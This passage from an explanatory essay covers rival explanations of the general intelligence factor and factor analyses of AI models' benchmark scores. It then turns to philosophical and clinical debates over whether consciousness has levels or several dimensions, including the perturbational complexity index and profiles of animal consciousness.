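Each process ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. The limits differ from person to person and need not correlate. If four processes have limits that vary independently and by the same amount, and every M_ij is 0.16, their final levels correlate at 0.5. This reproduces the correlation matrix of the four tests for a third time.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn were not convinced that psychologists needed a third model. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), they revived Thomson's model, partly in reply to the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues. Mutualism does have the advantage of making claims about development. In that model, processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they grow, so researchers can test it by following children over time.

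Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it specifies that the processes tests share are mainly executive ones, which keep a person focused on a task and shut out distractions. These processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of the task will fail both vocabulary and mental rotation questions. When someone who rarely loses track fails a vocabulary question, it is because they don't know the word, which is no guide to how well they rotate shapes.

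The bottleneck would explain why different mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability than among people of low ability, which a simple sum of processes does not explain. It would also explain why people's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that the executive processes still need a more precise definition. Their theory implies that a profile adds the most information beyond a total score when a person's scores are far apart, which is most likely among people of high ability.

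### What g does well

All these rivals accept the general factor as a description, and it has held up very well as one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that *g* strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health across many occupations. Shalizi thinks people exaggerate its predictive power but grants that it has some. Adding specific abilities to general intelligence improves long-range forecasts of important outcomes, according to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004).

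The general factor, *g*, doesn't depend on which tests a psychologist picks, at least when the batteries are broad. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three test batteries that the same people had taken and found that the three general factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) extended the result to five batteries.

This finding is weaker evidence that *g* is a real thing in the mind than it is sometimes taken to be. In Thomson's model, where every test samples half of the processes, the total scores on two separate batteries of ten tests would correlate at 0.91. Factor analysis removes the part specific to each test, so the batteries' general factors would correlate at 1. Two broad batteries agree because they sample the same pool, whether it holds one ability or a thousand processes. Kovacs and Conway, who reject *g* as a cause, accept the finding and cite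 it to show that IQ tests are not arbitrary.

The fact that *g* predicts outcomes doesn't show that it causes test scores either. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupation, and it predicts health and lifespan, but nobody has a high income because of their socioeconomic status. It summarizes those components, and Kovacs and Conway think *g* does the same for test scores. They compare *g* to indices such as the OECD's Better Life Index. Thomson had earlier compared factors to a cost-of-living index, while allowing that some of them might still be useful and influential.

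The explanations of the four-test matrix imply the same correlations but different effects of an intervention. If *g* is a cause, raising it should raise every score, whereas if it is a summary, an intervention can only raise its components.

| Explanation | What someone improves | What happens to the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| One common ability | The common ability | All four rise equally |
| One common ability | A skill specific to test 1 | Only test 1 rises |
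| Overlapping processes, as in the earlier table | Process A | Tests 1, 2 and 3 rise equally, and test 4 stays the same |
| Mutualism, with every M_ij at 0.16 | The limit of process 1, by 10 points | Process 1 rises by about 11 points and each of the others by about 3 |

Researchers need experiments, such as training studies, or knowledge of how the brain works to distinguish between possible explanations for a general factor. Correlations between test scores aren't enough, however many people take the tests.

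### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even if *g* were a real cause of the differences between people, it might not describe how any one person changes. Suppose all thousand people in the example take a vocabulary course, and each gains ten points on test 1 and nothing on the others. Adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves every correlation at 0.5, so the general factor still weights all four tests equally, even though everyone improved on only one.

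A pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who had only the comparison across people might wrongly conclude that a careless typist would make fewer mistakes by speeding up.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor model of differences between people does not by itself support claims about what happens within any one person. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar described when one can infer a process within a person from differences between people. The process has to be ergodic, meaning that the same statistical model holds for each person and that the averages and variances stay constant over time. Learning and growing up violate the second condition because they change the averages.

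Spearman ran into a version of this problem because the boys differed in age. Older boys ranked higher in school but were no better at telling tones apart. School rank and pitch discrimination correlated at 0.45 before he adjusted for age and at 0.69 afterward. The mix of ages had hidden part of the correlation, though it would have exaggerated the correlation if both abilities had improved with age. Krakauer sees a similar problem with AI models, because they are successive designs and not independent draws from a population.

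### One test in two populations

A test score can also mean different things in two groups. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. In the simplest case,

score = starting level + slope × ability + noise

and invariance requires both groups to have the same starting level and the same slope. Take a set of arithmetic problems written in long English sentences. Suppose that native speakers who are average at arithmetic score 50 and that equally able people who are still learning English score 40. The starting levels differ, so a comparison of the groups' averages would mistake a difference in English for a difference in arithmetic. If the slopes differ too, no fixed correction will repair the comparison, because the size of the error depends on how able the person is.

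A general factor in both groups doesn't rule this out, because correlations don't depend on averages. If all four tests in the example were ten points harder for one group, for reasons unrelated to ability, both groups would still show correlations of 0.5 and a first component with 62.5% of the variance. Researchers instead have to check whether people of the same overall ability in the two groups do equally well on each individual question.

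If a score of 105 goes with the same later grades in both groups, that does not show that the test measures the same thing in both. Shalizi explains why, drawing on work by the psychologist Roger Millsap. Suppose the groups have average abilities of 100 and 110, and that an invariant test has the same amount of noise in both, with ability accounting for 80% of the variance in scores. A person who scores 105 has probably had some good luck if they come from the first group, and some bad luck if they come from the second, so the best estimates of their ability are 104 and 106. If grades depend only on ability, the same score should therefore predict slightly different grades in the two groups. Identical predictions would be a reason to suspect that the test does not measure the groups in the same way.

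## Whether AI models' scores share a general factor

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. The scores correlate positively. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding benchmark. These correlations are stronger than those between human mental tests, which are typically about 0.45 to 0.50.

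These correlations depend on which models were tested. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a more general factor could underlie both.

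The three factors related differently to how developers had trained the models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), a contrast that a single index would hide. But 29 models are very few for estimating the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. The statistical fit was poor, although a Bayesian method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same three groups. One tiny instruction-tuned model scored four units below average on language modelling, which probably explains part of the −0.50.

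Also in 2023, David Ilić reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance in models' scores. A more careful follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a general factor that accounted for about 66%. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and filtered them down to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. Scores on the twelve tests they used correlated at 0.73 on average.

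Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. That model produced impossible results (negative variances), and they ended up with only one smaller factor, for reading and knowledge combined. Nine of the twelve tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that such a narrow set may have inflated the general factor. Long tests also raise correlations, because their scores contain less noise, but the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63. They call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid "intelligence" because the models may mainly show achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, rather than the capacity to solve novel problems.

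### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies decide which factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis is stricter, because it keeps a component only if random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks would rarely produce one as large. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and a second criterion to find eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Random scores for that many models and benchmarks would produce more than a dozen components that pass Kaiser's rule, so some of the eight may be noise.

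Zhu used results that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The main analysis covered twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the second did not meet either rule.

The first component's share of the variance also depends on the choice of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the ECI, it captured only about half the variance across benchmarks ranging from mathematics and coding to video, games and operating a computer. In Krakauer's analysis of five text benchmarks, it captured 90%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, but a broader set of tests should leave more variance for other components.

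Even scores on tests chosen for one kind of ability can share a strong general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative task. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that a letter-string reasoning test could predict. This is weak evidence for a separate creative ability, because one reasoning test captures only part of a model's general ability.

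*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that no analysis of scores can detect an ability that the benchmarks don't test or on which the models don't differ. The number of factors an analysis finds is therefore a minimum. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh give an example of what text benchmarks can miss. Their factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks found a single general factor. They also had models search boxes for hidden tokens, a task adapted from a test of working memory. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also got a text description. The text added no information, so the model's difficulty was with the image.

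### What the first component leaves out

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claudiness" because a colleague recognised the pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Claude's gap in mathematics has recently narrowed, which shows that developers can change such a pattern.

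Other studies also find patterns in scores that a general factor doesn't explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a general factor on a Hugging Face leaderboard, along with correlations that remain after accounting for it. Models that did better than their general level predicted on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a separate trait for each school and university subject. Most were close to the general trait, but mathematics and physics were more distinct from it.

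One way to test whether these leftovers matter is to hide some scores and try to predict them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this with a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its errors were smallest with two dimensions. Zhu hid one whole benchmark at a time, focusing on four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation on these four, while three factors predicted 81%. The extra factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better than the three factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.

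Parallel analysis kept only one factor in the same data, which is compatible with the prediction result. With 96 configurations, random data can produce a fairly large second component, and parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is larger than that. A smaller pattern can still improve predictions slightly. The improvement from 77% to 81% is useful but modest for someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

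### Krakauer's rise and fall of generality

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, with many scores missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores and the second for about 7%.

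Later models tend to be better at everything, which raises every correlation. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis still retained only the first component.

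Krakauer also split the models by period, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained ever larger models on more text, and later specialised. The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second component in that period seemed to separate this kind of careful search from recalling facts.

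The fall to 64% rests on four models, too few to measure a correlation. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across four models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.45 to nearly 1. Krakauer's simulations show that seven models with unrelated scores would give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. This would happen more often with four models, so the last row of the table is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer calls the small-sample results provisional and did not apply parallel analysis to this period.

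The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share also fell, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, because release dates within a period are too close together for the time trend to matter much. But the 2023–24 models differed widely in strength, from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, to Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models of early 2024. Correlations shrink when the models compared are more alike, and when strong models score near full marks, because the small differences that remain are mostly noise. The general factor could therefore appear to weaken even if the underlying abilities were as closely linked as before.

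Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after subtracting the first component. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and formed a reasoning cluster. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53 and formed a cluster Krakauer calls execution. Correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer takes these as evidence of trade-offs, in which models give up performance on one kind of task to gain on another.

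Negative correlations are almost inevitable after this subtraction, though. A pupil's five marks can't all be above their own average. Because this component weights the five tests about equally, the scores left after subtracting it must correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer found −0.24. The grouping of the benchmarks may still be informative, but the negative signs alone don't show a trade-off. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47, so models that were good at school mathematics for their time were usually also good at graduate-level science.

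The reasoning cluster wasn't stable either. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each period.

### Dates, variants and shared training

Zhu also adjusted for release date. In a three-factor analysis, this reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of about 15 points ran from −5 to +33, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell 24 points from 90.2%.

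Newer models are better because they have newer data and algorithms. Subtracting the time trend removes those improvements along with any coincidence of timing, so it doesn't isolate a purer form of general ability. The adjusted figure is more relevant to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, but the shared improvement is part of what someone tracking progress over several years wants to measure.

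Near-copies are another problem. Thousands of models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a much smaller number of originals, so a sample contains far less independent evidence than its size suggests. Removing near-copies doesn't necessarily shrink the general factor. The factor grew in Zhu's data when they were removed, and Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. The larger risk is that researchers will be too confident in small differences.

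Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of web text, which cover law, medicine, programming and most other subjects. A model that learns more from this text can improve on many benchmarks without having a single ability that helps with all of them. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and work to raise their scores on all of them. Krakauer points out that human intelligence testing has no equivalent of this feedback. Adjusting for release date removes only the part of these effects that grows steadily over time, so a well-funded developer could still beat its rivals on every test in the same month.

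### Separating model size from ability

Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) usually score higher on most tests, so a general factor might be little more than an indirect measure of parameter count. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which include logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

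Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which estimates several abilities and lets each depend on size:

ability_k = w_k × log(size) + deviation_k

transformed score_b = Σ_k L_bk × ability_k + error_b

In the first equation, w_k is how quickly ability *k* grows with model size, and a model can be better or worse than others of its size. In the second, L_bk is how strongly task *b* depends on ability *k*. The error term covers effects specific to a single task, such as confusing instructions. The transformation straightens the S-shaped relationship between ability and score and accounts for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

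Three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. The first covered simple tasks, such as counting objects, and improved even among small models. The second included sarcasm and logical deduction. The third involved keeping track of several steps and appeared mainly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a single general factor.

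Kearns's comparison doesn't support that explanation. The same analysis with transformed scores but without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor disappeared mainly because of the transformation. Three factors that all grow with size could also have a general factor above them. A more direct check, subtracting the score that size predicted on each task, reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the shared variation, but models of the same size still tend to do well or badly on many tasks at once.

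To test prediction, Kearns hid one set of questions at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models on that set and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat the component method on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set, on reasoning about sequences of events. The comparison with size alone is more informative. Both other methods did far better, so a model's performance on other tasks is a much better guide to its performance on a new task than its size is.

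### What the data can say about Spearman and Thomson

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, as in Spearman's account, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because developers fund work on many abilities at once to meet customer demand. Thomson's account also has no general ability, but it attributes the correlation between tests to mental processes they share.

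The evidence counts against the simplest versions of both explanations. If scores reflected one ability plus random noise, there wouldn't be a second component that lines up with a company's priorities, or extra factors that help to predict hidden benchmarks. If models improved together only because of their release dates, removing the time trend should have brought the correlations close to zero, but in Krakauer's data it left them at 0.71. More realistic versions all predict a large first component and some specialisation. Spearman's account allows for specific skills alongside a general ability, Thomson's allows some tests to share more processes than others, and developers can spend more on some abilities than on others.

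Telling these accounts apart takes experiments, as it does with people, but experiments are easier to run on AI models. A researcher could train one copy of a model on mathematics, leave another copy unchanged and compare them on coding, law and vision. Improvement only in mathematics would support the contingent account, improvement everywhere would support a common ability, and improvement mainly in related subjects would support overlapping processes. Burnell and colleagues' result on instruction tuning is weak evidence of this kind, because the models they compared also differed in many other ways.

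Epoch AI also suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it correlates with the rest. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The memory and reasoning tests of Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to such a benchmark, since developers have little commercial reason to train for them. Scores on them correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, which slightly favours the deep account. But only ten models were tested, and the tests are adapted from well-known ones that have probably been described many times online.

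## Why some scientists reject a single ladder of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have had a similar dispute about whether to use one scale or several, including whether a single scale even makes sense. Neurologists traditionally place people with severe brain injuries on a ladder of consciousness. Patients in a coma, at the bottom, keep their eyes closed and can't be woken. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have a fairly normal sleep-wake cycle, but show no sign of awareness. Those in a minimally conscious state show clear but inconsistent signs, such as following instructions only some of the time. Normal wakefulness is at the top, and many researchers put sleep and anaesthesia on the same ladder.

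*What is a global state of consciousness?* (McKilliam, 2020) traces the ladder to bedside tests. The best known is the Glasgow Coma Scale. Doctors usually score a patient's eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then add the three scores, so the total runs from 3 to 15. Different combinations of scores can give the same total. Healey and colleagues (2003) found that among American trauma patients with a total of 4, predicted mortality was 48% if the one point above the minimum came from movement, 27% if it came from speech and 19% if it came from eye opening.

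### Two arguments against levels

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that researchers should stop ranking global states of consciousness on a single ladder. A global state is a person's overall conscious condition, such as alert wakefulness, dreaming or sedation. In *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, Fortier-Davy and Millière read the case against the ladder as two separate arguments, so the second still applies if the first fails.

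The first argument is about the concept of consciousness:

1. If global states are levels of consciousness, a person in a higher state is more conscious than a person in a lower one.
2. Being conscious means having a subjective point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that person.
3. A creature either has a point of view or doesn't. It can't have more of one than another creature has.
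4. So global states aren't levels of consciousness.

McKilliam defends the third step by comparing consciousness to colour. When people call one shirt more colourful than another, they mean that it is brighter or more saturated. A drab grey-green is just as much a colour as fire-engine red, and likewise a faint experience is just as much an experience as a vivid one.

The second argument is about how global states differ:

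1. Global states differ in which contents can enter consciousness, and also in what the person can do with those contents, such as report them or use them to guide action.
2. One state can be ahead of another in the first respect and behind it in the second.
3. When that happens, neither state is higher overall.
4. So global states don't form a single order.

Some familiar states show how this can happen.

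| State | What enters consciousness | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur | Rich scenes and strong emotions, but little from the surroundings | Very little, except in lucid dreams, where the dreamer has some control |
| Light sedation | Fragments of the surroundings | Answer simple questions and follow simple instructions |
| Absence seizure, a lapse of several seconds with the eyes open | Little or nothing, as far as anyone can tell | Almost nothing |
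| Psychedelic state | Unusually vivid and abundant perceptions | Talk and act, but with poorer attention, memory and decisions |

A dreamer has richer experiences than a lightly sedated patient, but the patient can do more with theirs, so the two states can't be ranked on a single ladder. During an absence seizure, a person's eyes are open, but they probably experience less than someone who is dreaming. A ladder based on wakefulness would therefore put these two states in the wrong order.

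Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, applied the argument to drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, which some people say produce a "higher" state of consciousness. They considered that label inappropriate because the drugs seem to enhance perception while impairing thought.

Some pairs of states don't cross in this way. Alert wakefulness and the psychedelic state are each ahead of an absence seizure in both columns. The table therefore supports a partial order, in which only some pairs of states can be ranked, but it doesn't show that "more conscious" is always meaningless.

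### Can consciousness come in degrees after all?

In their 2016 reply to Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard accepted that global states of consciousness have several dimensions but argued that awareness of a particular thing also comes in degrees (Páleník, 2024, *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*). For example, someone may see a face clearly or only glimpse it. In later work they proposed that experiences vary in intensity, specificity and stability over time, and linked these to the strength, precision and duration of the brain's signals.

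Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016). By Páleník's account, they held that blurring changes the content of a perception but not the fact that the person is conscious. Both sides can describe the glimpsed face equally well, so they disagree largely about which differences count as differences in consciousness. Their dispute also has limited bearing on the ladder, because participants in a typical experiment on glimpsed images are wide awake throughout, and only their awareness of one image changes. Even if that awareness comes in degrees, a faint but steady image is still hard to rank against an intense but brief one.

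The philosopher Andrew Lee challenged both of the original arguments in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023). He responds to the first by proposing that having even a small amount of consciousness is enough to be conscious. Many ordinary properties work this way. For example, a door is either open or shut, but one open door can be more open than another. A sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures is therefore compatible with some conscious creatures being more conscious than others. More recently, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. They add that each side has to explain why some competent speakers seem confused about what "conscious" means.

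Lee replies to the second argument that something with several dimensions can still have a property that varies along only one. One box may be longer but narrower than another, yet their volumes can still be ranked. Similarly, global states could differ in many respects while the amount of consciousness was a single quantity.

In Lee's view, whether there is such a quantity depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, though most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. The clearest example is Integrated Information Theory, which identifies the quantity of consciousness with a number called Φ (phi). Φ measures how far the causal structure of a whole system goes beyond that of its parts, so on this theory consciousness has a single scale by definition. But researchers can calculate Φ only for very simple models, and nobody can measure it in a patient. One of the theory's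 founders also accepts that a plain grid of logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ. Páleník's main objection is that Φ has no link to any specific feature of experience or behaviour. There is therefore little independent reason to think Φ is the right measure of consciousness.

### When crossing profiles can still be ranked

Even without such a quantity, two states can sometimes be ranked when each scores higher than the other on some dimension. Fortier-Davy and Millière present critics of the ladder with a dilemma. Suppose Alice is richer and taller than Bob and has higher blood pressure. She is ahead on all three measures, but she isn't ahead overall, because the measures are unrelated. If the dimensions of consciousness are like that, even a state that scored higher on all of them wouldn't be a higher state. But if they are more like happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning,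 which all contribute to well-being, a state could be higher overall despite scoring slightly lower on one dimension.

The dilemma is a good objection to the claim that crossing profiles can never be ranked, but it doesn't show that they always can be. Suppose people score happiness and meaning out of ten. Alice scores 9 and 5, Bob 5 and 6, and Carol 5 and 8. If reasonable people disagree about the weights but all give meaning between half and twice the weight of happiness, they will all rank Alice above Bob, because Bob ranks higher only if meaning has more than four times the weight of happiness. They will disagree about Alice and Carol, because Carol ranks higher once meaning has more than about 1.3 times the weight.

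According to Páleník's general rule, everything can be ranked if there is only one acceptable way to combine the dimensions. If there are several, only the pairs that all of them order the same way can be ranked. If there is none, there is no overall order. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen showed that global states of consciousness have several dimensions, but that alone doesn't settle which case applies. Nobody has yet given a convincing reason to prefer one way of weighting those dimensions, so a partial order seems the most that the evidence supports.

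### Doubts about what is being ranked

Both sides assume that a global state is a definite thing with a place on a ladder or in a space of several dimensions. McKilliam considers several meanings that researchers have given to "level of consciousness" and finds a problem with each:

- **Wakefulness.** Dreamers are asleep but conscious, and doctors usually think that patients in a vegetative state are unconscious even when they are awake.
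- **The range of things a person is experiencing.** An experienced meditator may be fully alert while experiencing very little.
- **The range of things a person could experience.** Two people could have the same range, though only one of them can direct their attention or act on what they experience.
- **The vividness of the clearest experience.** A vegetative patient who felt one perfectly clear pain would count as being as conscious as a healthy person.

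McKilliam proposes that a global state specifies which of a creature's consciousness-related capacities, such as directing attention or forming long-term memories, are currently available. On this view, a global state is a kind of profile. Doctors have practical reasons to care about its separate parts, because a treatment could restore the full range of experience but leave the patient unable to act on any of it.

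The psychedelic state may not be a single state, which makes it a weaker example. Fortier-Davy and Millière point out that 25 to 75 micrograms of LSD generally makes the world feel strange without distorting vision, while doses above about 150 micrograms can cause full hallucinations. One person who took around 500 micrograms reported barely being able to see anything, the opposite of enhanced perception. With another drug, DMT, strong bodily sensations can abruptly give way to none at all. A profile of "the psychedelic state" therefore averages over opposite effects. This supports using several dimensions, but it also means that a profile needs to specify the dose and the time.

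### A single number that detects consciousness

Doctors still need to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, and the perturbational complexity index (PCI) gives them a single number to help them judge. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the patient's brain and record the electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. A computer then compresses the pattern of activity, much as it would compress a file. The PCI is low if the pattern is repetitive and compresses well, either because only a small area responds or because many areas respond in the same way. It is high if the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

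Silvia Casarotto and colleagues reported a validation of the index in 2016. They started with 150 people, 102 healthy and 48 with brain injuries, who could say either at the time or after waking whether they had been conscious. The conditions included wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and several kinds of anaesthesia. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error.

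The researchers had chosen the cut-off using these same people, so a perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. They then ran a harder test, applying the cut-off to 81 brain-injured patients who couldn't reliably communicate. It classed as conscious 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients (95%) and 9 of the 43 vegetative patients. Nobody could ask those nine whether they were aware, so they may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong.

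The index can be very good at this task without measuring a level of consciousness. Pregnancy tests detect a hormone that normally rises for about ten weeks and then falls. The test works because the hormone is well above its usual value in pregnant women, but the later fall doesn't mean that they are less pregnant. Similarly, Casarotto and colleagues checked PCI against answers to a yes-or-no question. Their results support the cut-off, but they don't show that a person with a PCI of 0.6 is more conscious than one with 0.5, or that equal steps on the index represent equal differences in consciousness. Bayne can therefore consistently reject levels of consciousness and, in later work that Páleník cites, support such measures as signs that isolated brain tissue might be conscious.

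This distinction matters when readings rise above the normal waking range. In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin* (2017), Schartner, Carhart-Harris, Barrett and colleagues measured the diversity of the brain's signals without a magnetic pulse. Earlier studies had found that this diversity is highest in wakefulness and REM sleep and lowest in coma and under general anaesthesia. Ketamine, LSD and psilocybin all raised it above its waking value. Schartner and colleagues concluded that the one-dimensional scale extends both above and below normal wakefulness.

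But Farnes and colleagues (2020) found that a low dose of ketamine increased the diversity of spontaneous signals while leaving PCI unchanged. Someone on ketamine is therefore above the normal level of consciousness by one measure but not the other. Both measures fall when people lose consciousness, so a researcher who had compared only waking and unconscious people could easily have thought the measures were equivalent.

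It can also be hard to know why a reading is low. Some studies have found less complex brain signals in people with ADHD or anorexia. Páleník notes that there is currently no way to tell whether this reflects a difference in their experience or a feature of the brain that doesn't affect consciousness.

Some defenders of single measures make a more modest claim. *The entropic brain today* accepts that consciousness has many dimensions but links the diversity of spontaneous brain activity to just one of them, the felt breadth of experience. This link is easier to test than a claim about consciousness as a whole, because researchers can ask people how expansive an experience felt. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* is also sympathetic to a multidimensional approach, but it treats simple measures as useful practical guides and notes that they dominate experimental work.

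Profiles can also be useful in the clinic. Páleník describes an EEG examination with eight tasks, none of which requires the patient to move or speak. One tests whether the brain reacts to the patient's own name. Combining the results helped distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients, and it gave doctors a profile of each patient's remaining abilities, which a single complexity score can't provide. It isn't clear how many of the tasks measure consciousness itself, though, because a brain can process some sounds without the person being aware of them.

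### Profiles for animals

If one ladder doesn't fit different human states of consciousness, it is even less likely to fit different species. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) write that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They propose giving each species a profile with five dimensions.

Perceptual richness is how finely an animal consciously perceives the world. It has to be measured separately for each sense, because elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans and less detailed experiences of sight. Researchers also have to separate conscious from unconscious perception. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still use information from it. One possible test for conscious perception is trace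 conditioning, in which a puff of air to the eye follows a tone after a gap of about a second. Humans seem to learn the connection only if they are aware of both events and their timing, so an animal that learns it may be aware of them too.

Evaluative richness concerns how finely an animal's experiences vary in how good or bad they feel. In one experiment, rats had to enter a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution. They tolerated lower temperatures for sweeter drinks, which suggests that they compared taste and cold on a common scale. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs.

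Unity is the degree to which an animal has one point of view at a time. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, so researchers have trained pigeons on a task with one eye and tested them with the other. The pigeons could transfer what they had learned when they saw it in the lower front part of the visual field, which guides pecking, but almost none could when they saw it in the upper and side parts.

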